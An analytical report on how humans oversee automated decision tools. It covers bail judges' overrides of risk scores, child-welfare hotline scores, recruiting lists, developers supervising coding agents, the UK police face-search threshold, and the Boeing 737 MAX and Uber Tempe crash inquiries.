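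The experiment compares two scores, so it cannot show what would happen without any score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have ignored the scores or discounted small differences between them. They still treat the scores as meaningful inputs because high-scoring applicants were admitted more often. But the models had learned to predict admission decisions, so this would happen even if nobody looked at the scores.

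Reviewers who ignore a score are unaffected by its arbitrary variation, but they also won't benefit if an operator recalibrates it to be more accurate. The university also gave officers the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. When a score triggers a default action, its arbitrary variation affects the outcome more directly.

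### When judges override the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges override risk scores at high rates, and that there is little evidence on when doing so improves decisions. An overall override rate can mislead because it can hide differences between types of recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and detaining 20. If a judge detains ten of the 80 and releases ten of the 20, she overrides 20% of all the recommendations but half of the recommendations to detain.

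It is also hard to tell whether she was right. Suppose four of the ten people she released commit new offences. Her overrides prevented more offences than they allowed only if more than four of the ten she detained would have offended, and no one can observe that because they were in jail. Researchers can estimate the number if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. A more lenient judge will then have released similar people, and researchers can check their records for new offences. The estimate fails if the lenient judge chose whom to release using information that is not in the file.

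Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) applied methods of this kind to bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events.

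This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's distinction between two kinds of extra information in a courtroom. A judge may notice real evidence of risk that the tool does not record, such as a gang tattoo, but is also exposed to noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. The benefit of review depends on separating the two.

An operator therefore needs to know more than the average accuracy of its reviewers. If the same shares held in a team of 20, ending all overrides would improve the work of 18 people and waste the skill of two. The operator could instead study what those two do and teach it to the others, or send those two the cases where outside information matters most. It would first need many decisions from each person, because some people will rank near the top by luck if the ranking is based on only a few cases.

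Judges also consider more than the risk of new offences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the introduction of risk scores for felony sentencing in Virginia. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but a judge may also hold them less responsible. If reoffending is the only measure, such an override counts as an error, even though the judge may have intended the trade-off.

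The Virginia judges used the scores less over time, and the expected gains in public safety did not appear. Other changes in sentencing at the same time can distort a study of a new tool's introduction, but this one followed judges for longer than a laboratory session can. The decline in use suggests that an operator should not assume early results will last.

Overrides can also introduce unequal treatment. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Alex Albright (2019) of a bail reform in Kentucky that tied a recommended default to the risk score. Judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on comparable white defendants. Defendants can be compared only on recorded data, so unrecorded differences between cases could account for some of the gap. An operator should still record the direction of overrides for each group, since a single override rate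 would not show this pattern.

Even complete override records may miss part of what people do. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin (2021), who observed a police department and a criminal court. Staff resisted the tools, and where the tools were adopted, discretion tended to shift to stages of the work that were harder to see. For example, if a clerk can change the inputs to a score, the judge may have nothing to override.

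### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Some American child-welfare hotlines give their screeners a risk score for each call to help them decide whether to investigate a family. At the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. This allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare screeners' decisions when the score was right and when it was wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

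This is more encouraging than the heart-sound experiment, where few participants noticed that the AI was failing. One likely reason is that those participants had only a recording, while a screener can compare the score with the caller's account, which makes the screener a partly independent source. The hotline's fault also left many scores correct, unlike the fault in the experiment, so screeners could continue to rely on the tool in general.

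The study still cannot show that human review made the fault harmless. Screeners followed wrong scores less often, but they still followed some. The fault also was not randomly assigned to calls. If it was more common in certain kinds of cases, and screeners tended to override the tool in those cases anyway, the difference in how often they followed scores would partly reflect the type of case rather than the detection of errors. Even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk, so a decision that matches it may be wrong.

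Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined the same tool's effect on racial disparity. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap between the rates at which black and white children's cases went forward for investigation was 9%, and would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. The 20% is hypothetical because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The smaller gap also does not show that the workers chose the right families, because they could have narrowed it either by identifying cases that the tool overrated or by passing over children who needed help.

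A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, which Lee and colleagues also cite, supports the idea that people add information of their own. Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers had plausibly used context from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions. This estimate does not show that the advisers' choices were better.

### Gender balance in recruiting

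*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares AI alone, people alone and the two together in a working system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The study covers 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, an AI system listed 100 suitable people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could consult the list or skip it, and then search the database themselves before contacting candidates. The recruiters did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

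Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and a ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance. For AI alone, they calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had simply contacted the people at the top of the list.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
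|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list: all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from the list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who used the list: candidates from their own searches | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest result. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence for this, because the recruiters chose which vacancies to use the list for, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed. Many industries are dominated by one gender, so the two sets of vacancies could have different ratios whatever the recruiters did.

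The AI made a list for every vacancy, including those where recruiters skipped it, which allows a rough check of whether the vacancies themselves differed. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.70 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. The mix of vacancies alone may therefore account for a difference of about 0.03, most of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI.

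The comparison within the vacancies where recruiters used the list is stronger because it involves the same jobs. The ratio would have been 0.71 if recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates, but it was 0.79 for the people they chose from the list. In the European Commission's laboratory experiment, by contrast, a biased model led professionals to discriminate against women. One difference is that the Jobindex recruiters had a list of 100 people and a database to search, while the professionals in the experiment had to choose between two applicants. People may correct an AI's bias more easily when they can look for alternatives.

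A ratio near 1 does not prove that the process is fair. Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates with everyone whose CV was available, not only with those qualified for the job, and Jobindex did not know who was hired. The overall ratio also hides differences between occupations. Among people with CVs in the relevant field, women were 0.59 times as likely as men to be contacted for work as an electrician and 3.19 times as likely for work in hairdressing and personal care. Better balance did not seem to lower the quality of matches, since vacancies with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of candidates who responded positively.

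### Developers who oversee software agents

Radiologists and recruiters review a single output, such as a score or a list. An agent that writes software may change many files and run many commands before it presents a result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they oversaw the agents they used in their jobs.

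The developers described four kinds of oversight: configuring the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it while it ran and reviewing its code afterwards. The first two take place before the agent has made any mistake, and much of the research on oversight overlooks them. They also save work, because a developer who corrects a misunderstanding in a one-page plan does not have to find its consequences in 50 changed files.

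Reviewing the finished code was difficult, and the developers used shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, draws on the same interviews and mentions another shortcut, assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. It also reports that experienced developers relied too much on the agent when working in a programming language new to them.

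Tests are a form of cross-check, and their value depends on whether they are independent of the code. If the agent misunderstood the task and wrote both, the code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing. Tests that a developer wrote beforehand would not share that misunderstanding, but they cover only the situations the developer thought of. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research that found patches that passed their tests but did not work.

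The interviews had no comparison group. They show what kinds of oversight exist, but not how common each is or how many errors it catches. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers. Developers had to use agents at least once a week to take part, so the sample excludes anyone who had given up on agents, perhaps because overseeing them took too much effort. People may also describe their reviews as more careful than they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find oversight even harder, which is plausible, but their study did not test this.

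Agents also increase the amount of work to review. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which organisations that used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, merged 26% more changes into their software than organisations that did not. Organisations choose whether to adopt an agent, so some of the difference may come from their other characteristics. But a 26% increase could overwhelm a reviewer who was already busy 80% of the time. They would have slightly more work than hours, and by the queueing theory described earlier, their backlog would keep growing. If the number of changes doubled, reviewers with little idle time could keep up only by spending about half as long on each. The team would then look more productive when measured by merged changes, even though each change received less scrutiny.

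### Whether oversight skills survive

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the design of current agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Agents produce records of their actions faster than people can read them, and ask for permission so often that users start to approve requests without thinking, which is known as approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, users also get less practice at the task and lose track of its details, which leaves them poorly prepared when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less able to take over as the machine does more.

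The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop. Developers often train language models on people's reactions to the models' outputs. If users approve actions without checking them, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training will reinforce the errors users missed. The same happens when an operator recalibrates a benefits agent on the decisions of careless caseworkers.

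The evidence for the steps in this argument is uneven. Much of it comes from older forms of automation, people's accounts of their own work, or studies of chatbots. To show that an agent's design erodes skill, a study would have to follow similar people with and without the agent and test both groups at intervals. The interviews with developers did not do this.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that points out possible growths helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients instead of 40.4%. But in a separate study of doctors who had begun to use such software routinely, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

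This second study compares examinations before and after the software arrived, so other changes could have contributed to the result. Doctors may have had more patients or less time. They may also have used the software for only some types of patient, in which case the patients examined without it would no longer be typical. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof of harm.

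Even if the loss is real, the benefit may outweigh it. Taken at face value, the two results imply that the software raises detection by 14.4 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, so detection rises overall if doctors use it in more than about 30% of examinations. This is only a rough guide because the studies had different starting rates. It also leaves out the most important harm for oversight, which is that doctors who have lost some skill may be less able to notice what the software misses while it is on. Comparing examinations done without the software cannot measure that harm.

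The MASAI trial provides less evidence about radiologists' skill than its length suggests. Before each session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the comparison group, so they read without AI in about half their sessions. Radiologists at a screening service that used AI for every scan would not get this practice, and they might gradually become less accurate than those in the trial. The service could avoid this by giving a random tenth of scans a standard double reading. The reduction in workload would fall from 44% to about 40%, and the service would have a continuing record of how well its radiologists read without AI.

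## The UK police face-search threshold, 2024 to 2026

British police used all three corrections after learning that their face-search software made more false matches for some groups than for others. They raised the threshold, lowered it again within weeks, and then relied on trained reviewers and corroboration from other evidence. The software only suggests matches, so it is not an agent, but the police had the same options as an agent's operator.

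### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. An investigator with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, sends it to a trained operator. Software from Cognitec then scores how similar each custody photograph is to the picture and lists the best matches. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

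A face search has a maximum number of photographs it can list and a threshold, the lowest score a photograph needs to be listed. As Noyes and Moreton explain in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, a system can return a list of fixed length, such as the top 50, or only the photographs above a threshold. If the person has no photograph in the database, a fixed-length list will contain only wrong faces, while a threshold allows the list to be empty.

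The operator compares the photographs by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who compares them again. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, so the officer is supposed to find corroboration before acting on it.

### What the laboratory measured

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, reports the test results. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people recruited from police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. The person had a photograph in this collection in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match above the threshold was a false positive.

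Without a threshold, the software put the right photograph at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Adding a threshold removed false positives but also some correct matches:

| Threshold | Searches that found the right person | Searches for an absent person that returned someone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
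| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for people in the collection and 1,000 for people who are not. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 loses 16 correct identifications and prevents 25 false positives. That is worthwhile if a false positive does at least two-thirds as much harm as a missed identification. Raising it again to 0.90 loses another 55 correct identifications and prevents only two more false positives, so a false positive would have to do about 27 times as much harm as a missed identification for the change to be worthwhile.

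The averages hide large differences between groups:

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.80 | Right person found at 0.85 | Right person found at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
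| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the 0.1% rate for White women. The exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for White women is based on very few false positives, perhaps only one. But the gap between White subjects and Black and Asian subjects is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 13% of Black subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. The scores themselves differ between groups, which is a separate problem from the conflict caused by different base rates that the impossibility results describe.

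The table also suggests that separate thresholds could fix only part of the problem. The software gives Asian subjects high scores whether the match is right or wrong, so a higher threshold for them would remove most of their false positives while losing few correct matches. Black men tend to get lower scores than Black women. With thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.80 for Black men and White subjects, the software would find 98% to 99% of each group. The false positive rates would then be 1.2% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White subjects, a smaller but still large gap. Separate thresholds would also require someone to guess an unknown person's ethnicity from a camera image, and might not be lawful.

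### Who a false match affects

The person harmed by a false match is usually not the one in the camera image, but someone in the database who looks similar and becomes a possible suspect. Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the image, so the result also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated what would happen at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests:

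| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

If every group were searched equally often, Black women would make up 37% of the false top matches. The laboratory therefore notes that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the software. It also found that raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group but increases the relative imbalance between groups, so a ratio between groups is a poor guide to whether a new threshold has made people safer.

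The software probably performs worse in police work than it did in the test. Most of the test photographs were clear and well posed, unlike many camera images. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances to return a lookalike. If every additional photograph carried the same independent risk, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to roughly 20% of searches. That is likely an overestimate, because false matches tend to cluster around certain faces, but even a threshold that produced no false positives in the test could produce some in use.

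### The threshold goes up and comes down

Earlier Home Office tests, run after an upgrade in 2021, found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences in error rates between ethnic groups. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* made these tests, and much of what followed, widely known in December 2025. It drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC).

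Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold. The documents say that this greatly reduced the effect of the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained of fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey say it did so the month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises the police inspectorate's later report, says the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

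The public learned of the bias a year later, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had heard about it only a week earlier. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing not to have been told sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

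The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the software found the right person in more than 99% of test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software achieves that rate only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positive rates clearly differ between groups.

### The police case and the critics' case

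Police argue that a search that returns nobody cannot help to solve a crime. According to the NPCC documents, forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) also sees value in the searches, saying in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that they can quickly identify suspects and missing or dead people, and reduce the need to publish images of people in the media.

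The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much of this value was lost. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven correct identifications per 100 searches for people in the collection. The fall in police work was much larger, perhaps because many of the lost matches were false positives, which the change was meant to remove. Or poor camera images may give even correct matches low scores, so that the higher threshold removed many of them too. The laboratory warned that image quality affects scores and that the police might have to adjust the threshold to suit their images.

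The police could have distinguished between these explanations by counting how many past searches that led to a confirmed identification would have fallen below the new threshold. They may not have had the records for this. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the software, and generally could not clearly show that it had improved their performance.

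The best available figure comes from Scotland, where the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the Police National Database, or 1.5%. The NPCC's figure is much higher, at 56%, probably because it includes any search that returned a possible match, while the Scottish figure counts only matches that someone had judged useful. If Scottish searches returned possible matches at the NPCC's rate, only about one in 37 of the searches with a possible match produced a positive match or lead. This estimate is rough because practices may differ between forces, but it suggests that counting possible matches greatly overstates what the police gain from a lower threshold.

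Critics object that the police benefit while people who resemble a suspect bear the risk. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights and that false matches also waste police time. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop using the software at its current settings, and suggests that face searches might be acceptable with limits like those on DNA and fingerprints. It says police wrongfully arrested a man, whom they held for nine hours, and a roofer, who ended up in court. Two cases cannot show how often this happens or whether the lower threshold was responsible.

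The disagreement is partly about how much each kind of error matters, which differs between investigations. A missed identification matters much more in a murder case than in a case of minor theft, so the police could have used a lower threshold for serious crimes and a higher one for the rest. As Wilding and Boffey describe them, the police documents present the choice as one threshold for all searches.

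### Whether reviewers can catch the false matches

A low threshold is easier to defend if reviewers remove the false matches before anyone acts on them. When the Home Office published the laboratory's results, it said that an operator and an investigating officer must both check every match. It also said police were confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias. The laboratory had not tested whether they did, because human review was outside the scope of its work.

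The two visual checks are not fully independent, because the operator and the officer look at the same pair of photographs that the software compared. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, some of the lookalikes that misled the software also misled untrained volunteers. Trained operators would probably do better, but the second check adds little if the same faces mislead both the operator and the officer.

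Corroboration can add information the photographs lack, such as a phone record that places the suspect in another town. The source has to be independent here too. Showing a witness the custody photograph might only repeat the error, because the witness could also mistake a lookalike for the offender. This safeguard therefore depends on whether officers look for other evidence and understand why they need it.

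### What the inspectorate found

The Home Secretary asked HMICFRS to examine these safeguards, and it reported in November 2026. It found that police had taken steps to deal with the bias but needed to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. Some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, and officers did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, officers in a small number of cases relied on the software so heavily that they took inappropriate investigative action.

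Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match, but less experienced ones often did not. Biometric Update reports that the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches. This made the safeguard weakest among the people most likely to use the software. Training and guidance mainly covered the operators who run searches, not the investigators who decide what to do with the results.

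The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the database, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. The respondents chose to answer and were only 13% of eligible users, so they may know more or less than the rest. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the Home Office's confidence in established training. By December 2025, police had also reissued their guidance to remind users of the safeguards, and some respondents may have read it without counting it as training.

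Poor images made the reviewers' task harder. Officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found custody photographs that police should already have deleted. Each one exposes another person to the risk of a false match, whatever the threshold.

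### Audits and wrongful arrests

National rules require forces to audit 1% of their face-search records. The inspectorate's report gives NPCC figures on how many did so:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

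These figures add up to 43, the number of police forces in England and Wales, so only 12 forces had shown that they met the minimum. Some of the 22 may have done audits but not reported them properly.

Even if a small force complied fully with the audit rule, the results would reveal little about its error rate. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 searches in the year to March 2026, while two made more than 25,000. A force with 1,000 searches must audit ten, and a sample that small has a 95% chance of including an error only if at least 26% of searches contain one. A force with 25,000 searches must audit 250, which gives the same chance if about 1.2% of searches contain an error. A fixed minimum number of audited searches would be more useful for small forces than a fixed percentage.

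Some of the problems arise before any search. The ICO audited five forces and gave Greater Manchester Police only "limited" assurance about its use of these searches. The force had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined responsibilities, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. West Yorkshire Police received the better rating of "reasonable".

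With records this poor, the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database as of November 2025. But a force that does not record how a match led to an arrest may never connect a later release to the search. No one knows how many people police questioned over a false match but did not arrest.

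Measuring the effect of bias would take more than better records of individual arrests, because a false match can happen to someone from any demographic group and bias shows only in how often it happens to each. The police would need to record the false matches that reviewers rejected as well as those they accepted, and the group of each person affected. They could then compare how many false matches the software produced for each group with how many passed review and corroboration.

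### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, Idemia's MBSS, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference in performance between groups. That doesn't by itself show that the new algorithm is better, because the laboratory also found no statistically significant differences in the old software's false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85. To be an improvement, the new algorithm has to keep finding the right people at a threshold that treats groups similarly, including from poor camera images. Otherwise forces could lose leads again and face the same pressure to lower the threshold.

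In December 2025, the Home Office expected operational testing to begin early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the new algorithm was due to enter service later that year. By November 2026, the government planned to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The old software therefore remained in use more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

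HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, several of which concern the people who use the software. It wants every force to have a policy on face searches by mid-2027, and a national system with mandatory training by the end of that year. A more accurate algorithm would produce fewer false matches for reviewers to catch, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot, as in the face-matching experiment. Investigators would also have fewer chances to learn that a convincing match can be wrong.

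## What accident investigations and public inquiries found

The police inspectors had only poor records to work from, but the investigators of two aircraft crashes, a test-car death, an Australian debt scheme and a Dutch welfare model could trace what went wrong to particular decisions about settings, cross-checks and human review. Not all of these systems were AI. Boeing's flight software followed fixed rules, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said the Australian scheme was not technically an AI system either. But both took consequential actions automatically, so their operators faced the same choices as an AI agent's operator.

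### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack (the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air) seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), which summarises the Indonesian investigators' final report, says the sensor gave MCAS wrong information. Five months later, similar problems led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people, and authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

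The missing check was a comparison of the two sensors. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely steep reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will wrongly push the nose down at that rate. If it acts only when both sensors agree, and their faults are independent, the rate falls to one flight in ten billion. A shared cause such as ice would make the real rate higher. The comparison also makes the software unavailable when either sensor is faulty, which happens on about two flights in 100,000. It is still worthwhile if pilots can safely finish a flight without the software.

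Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a malfunction. According to AirlineRatings, which quotes the Indonesian report, Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing had not told pilots about the MCAS software, and when it activated repeatedly, the crew did not understand what was happening. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses were incorrect and did not fit the hazard rating it had given a malfunction. In terms of the escalation rule, Boeing's assumed value for h, the chance that the person's decision will be right, did not hold for pilots facing an unfamiliar fault.

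Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and limited the software's authority over the aircraft. Comparing the sensors catches a fault in one of them. The limit on authority reduces the harm if both are wrong and gives the pilots a better chance to recover. Boeing's chief executive said the changes would prevent the conditions of the accident from ever recurring, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

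The investigators listed nine contributing factors, including problems with maintenance and training as well as the software, and one investigator said the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). Better maintenance might well have saved this flight, but every other 737 MAX would still have depended on a single sensor, and that dependence contributed to the second crash.

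### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

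| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second |
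| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety operator starts to steer |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The changing labels indicated uncertainty, but they did not cause the car to slow down or alert the operator.

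Uber had introduced the one-second delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and sudden braking or swerving can be dangerous. Other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in about a year and a half, though those crashes may have had other causes. Like a higher threshold, the delay reduces false alarms but slows the response to real hazards. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during that second. Uber expected the operator to take over in an emergency, but the system gave her no warning when the delay began.

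Two other settings made the delay more dangerous. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the severity of the impact. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that, under this limit, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low 30s. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, it would have fallen to the low 20s. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved little unless the system also recognised the danger sooner or braked harder.

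The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could have served as a cross-check, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

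The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only remaining safeguard. Until about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

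Uber could have noticed the problem, because each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even with so few checks, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in the 11 months to February 2018.

Testing resumed nine months after the crash. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and put a second person back in the car. A new camera alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so that result cannot show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at the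 higher speed.

### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*).

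*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the crash before it was clear whether Vasquez would face charges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology. One of the paper's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency cooling pumps. News coverage at first blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the indirect reading the operators used was wrong.

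The Uber crash fits the idea only in part. When Elish wrote, it was still possible that Vasquez had been looking at the screen she used for work. Later evidence that she was streaming a programme, and would otherwise have had time to react, increases her share of the responsibility. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road constantly. Uber had chosen a safeguard that depended on a task people are known to do badly, and had then removed the colleague who might have kept her attentive.

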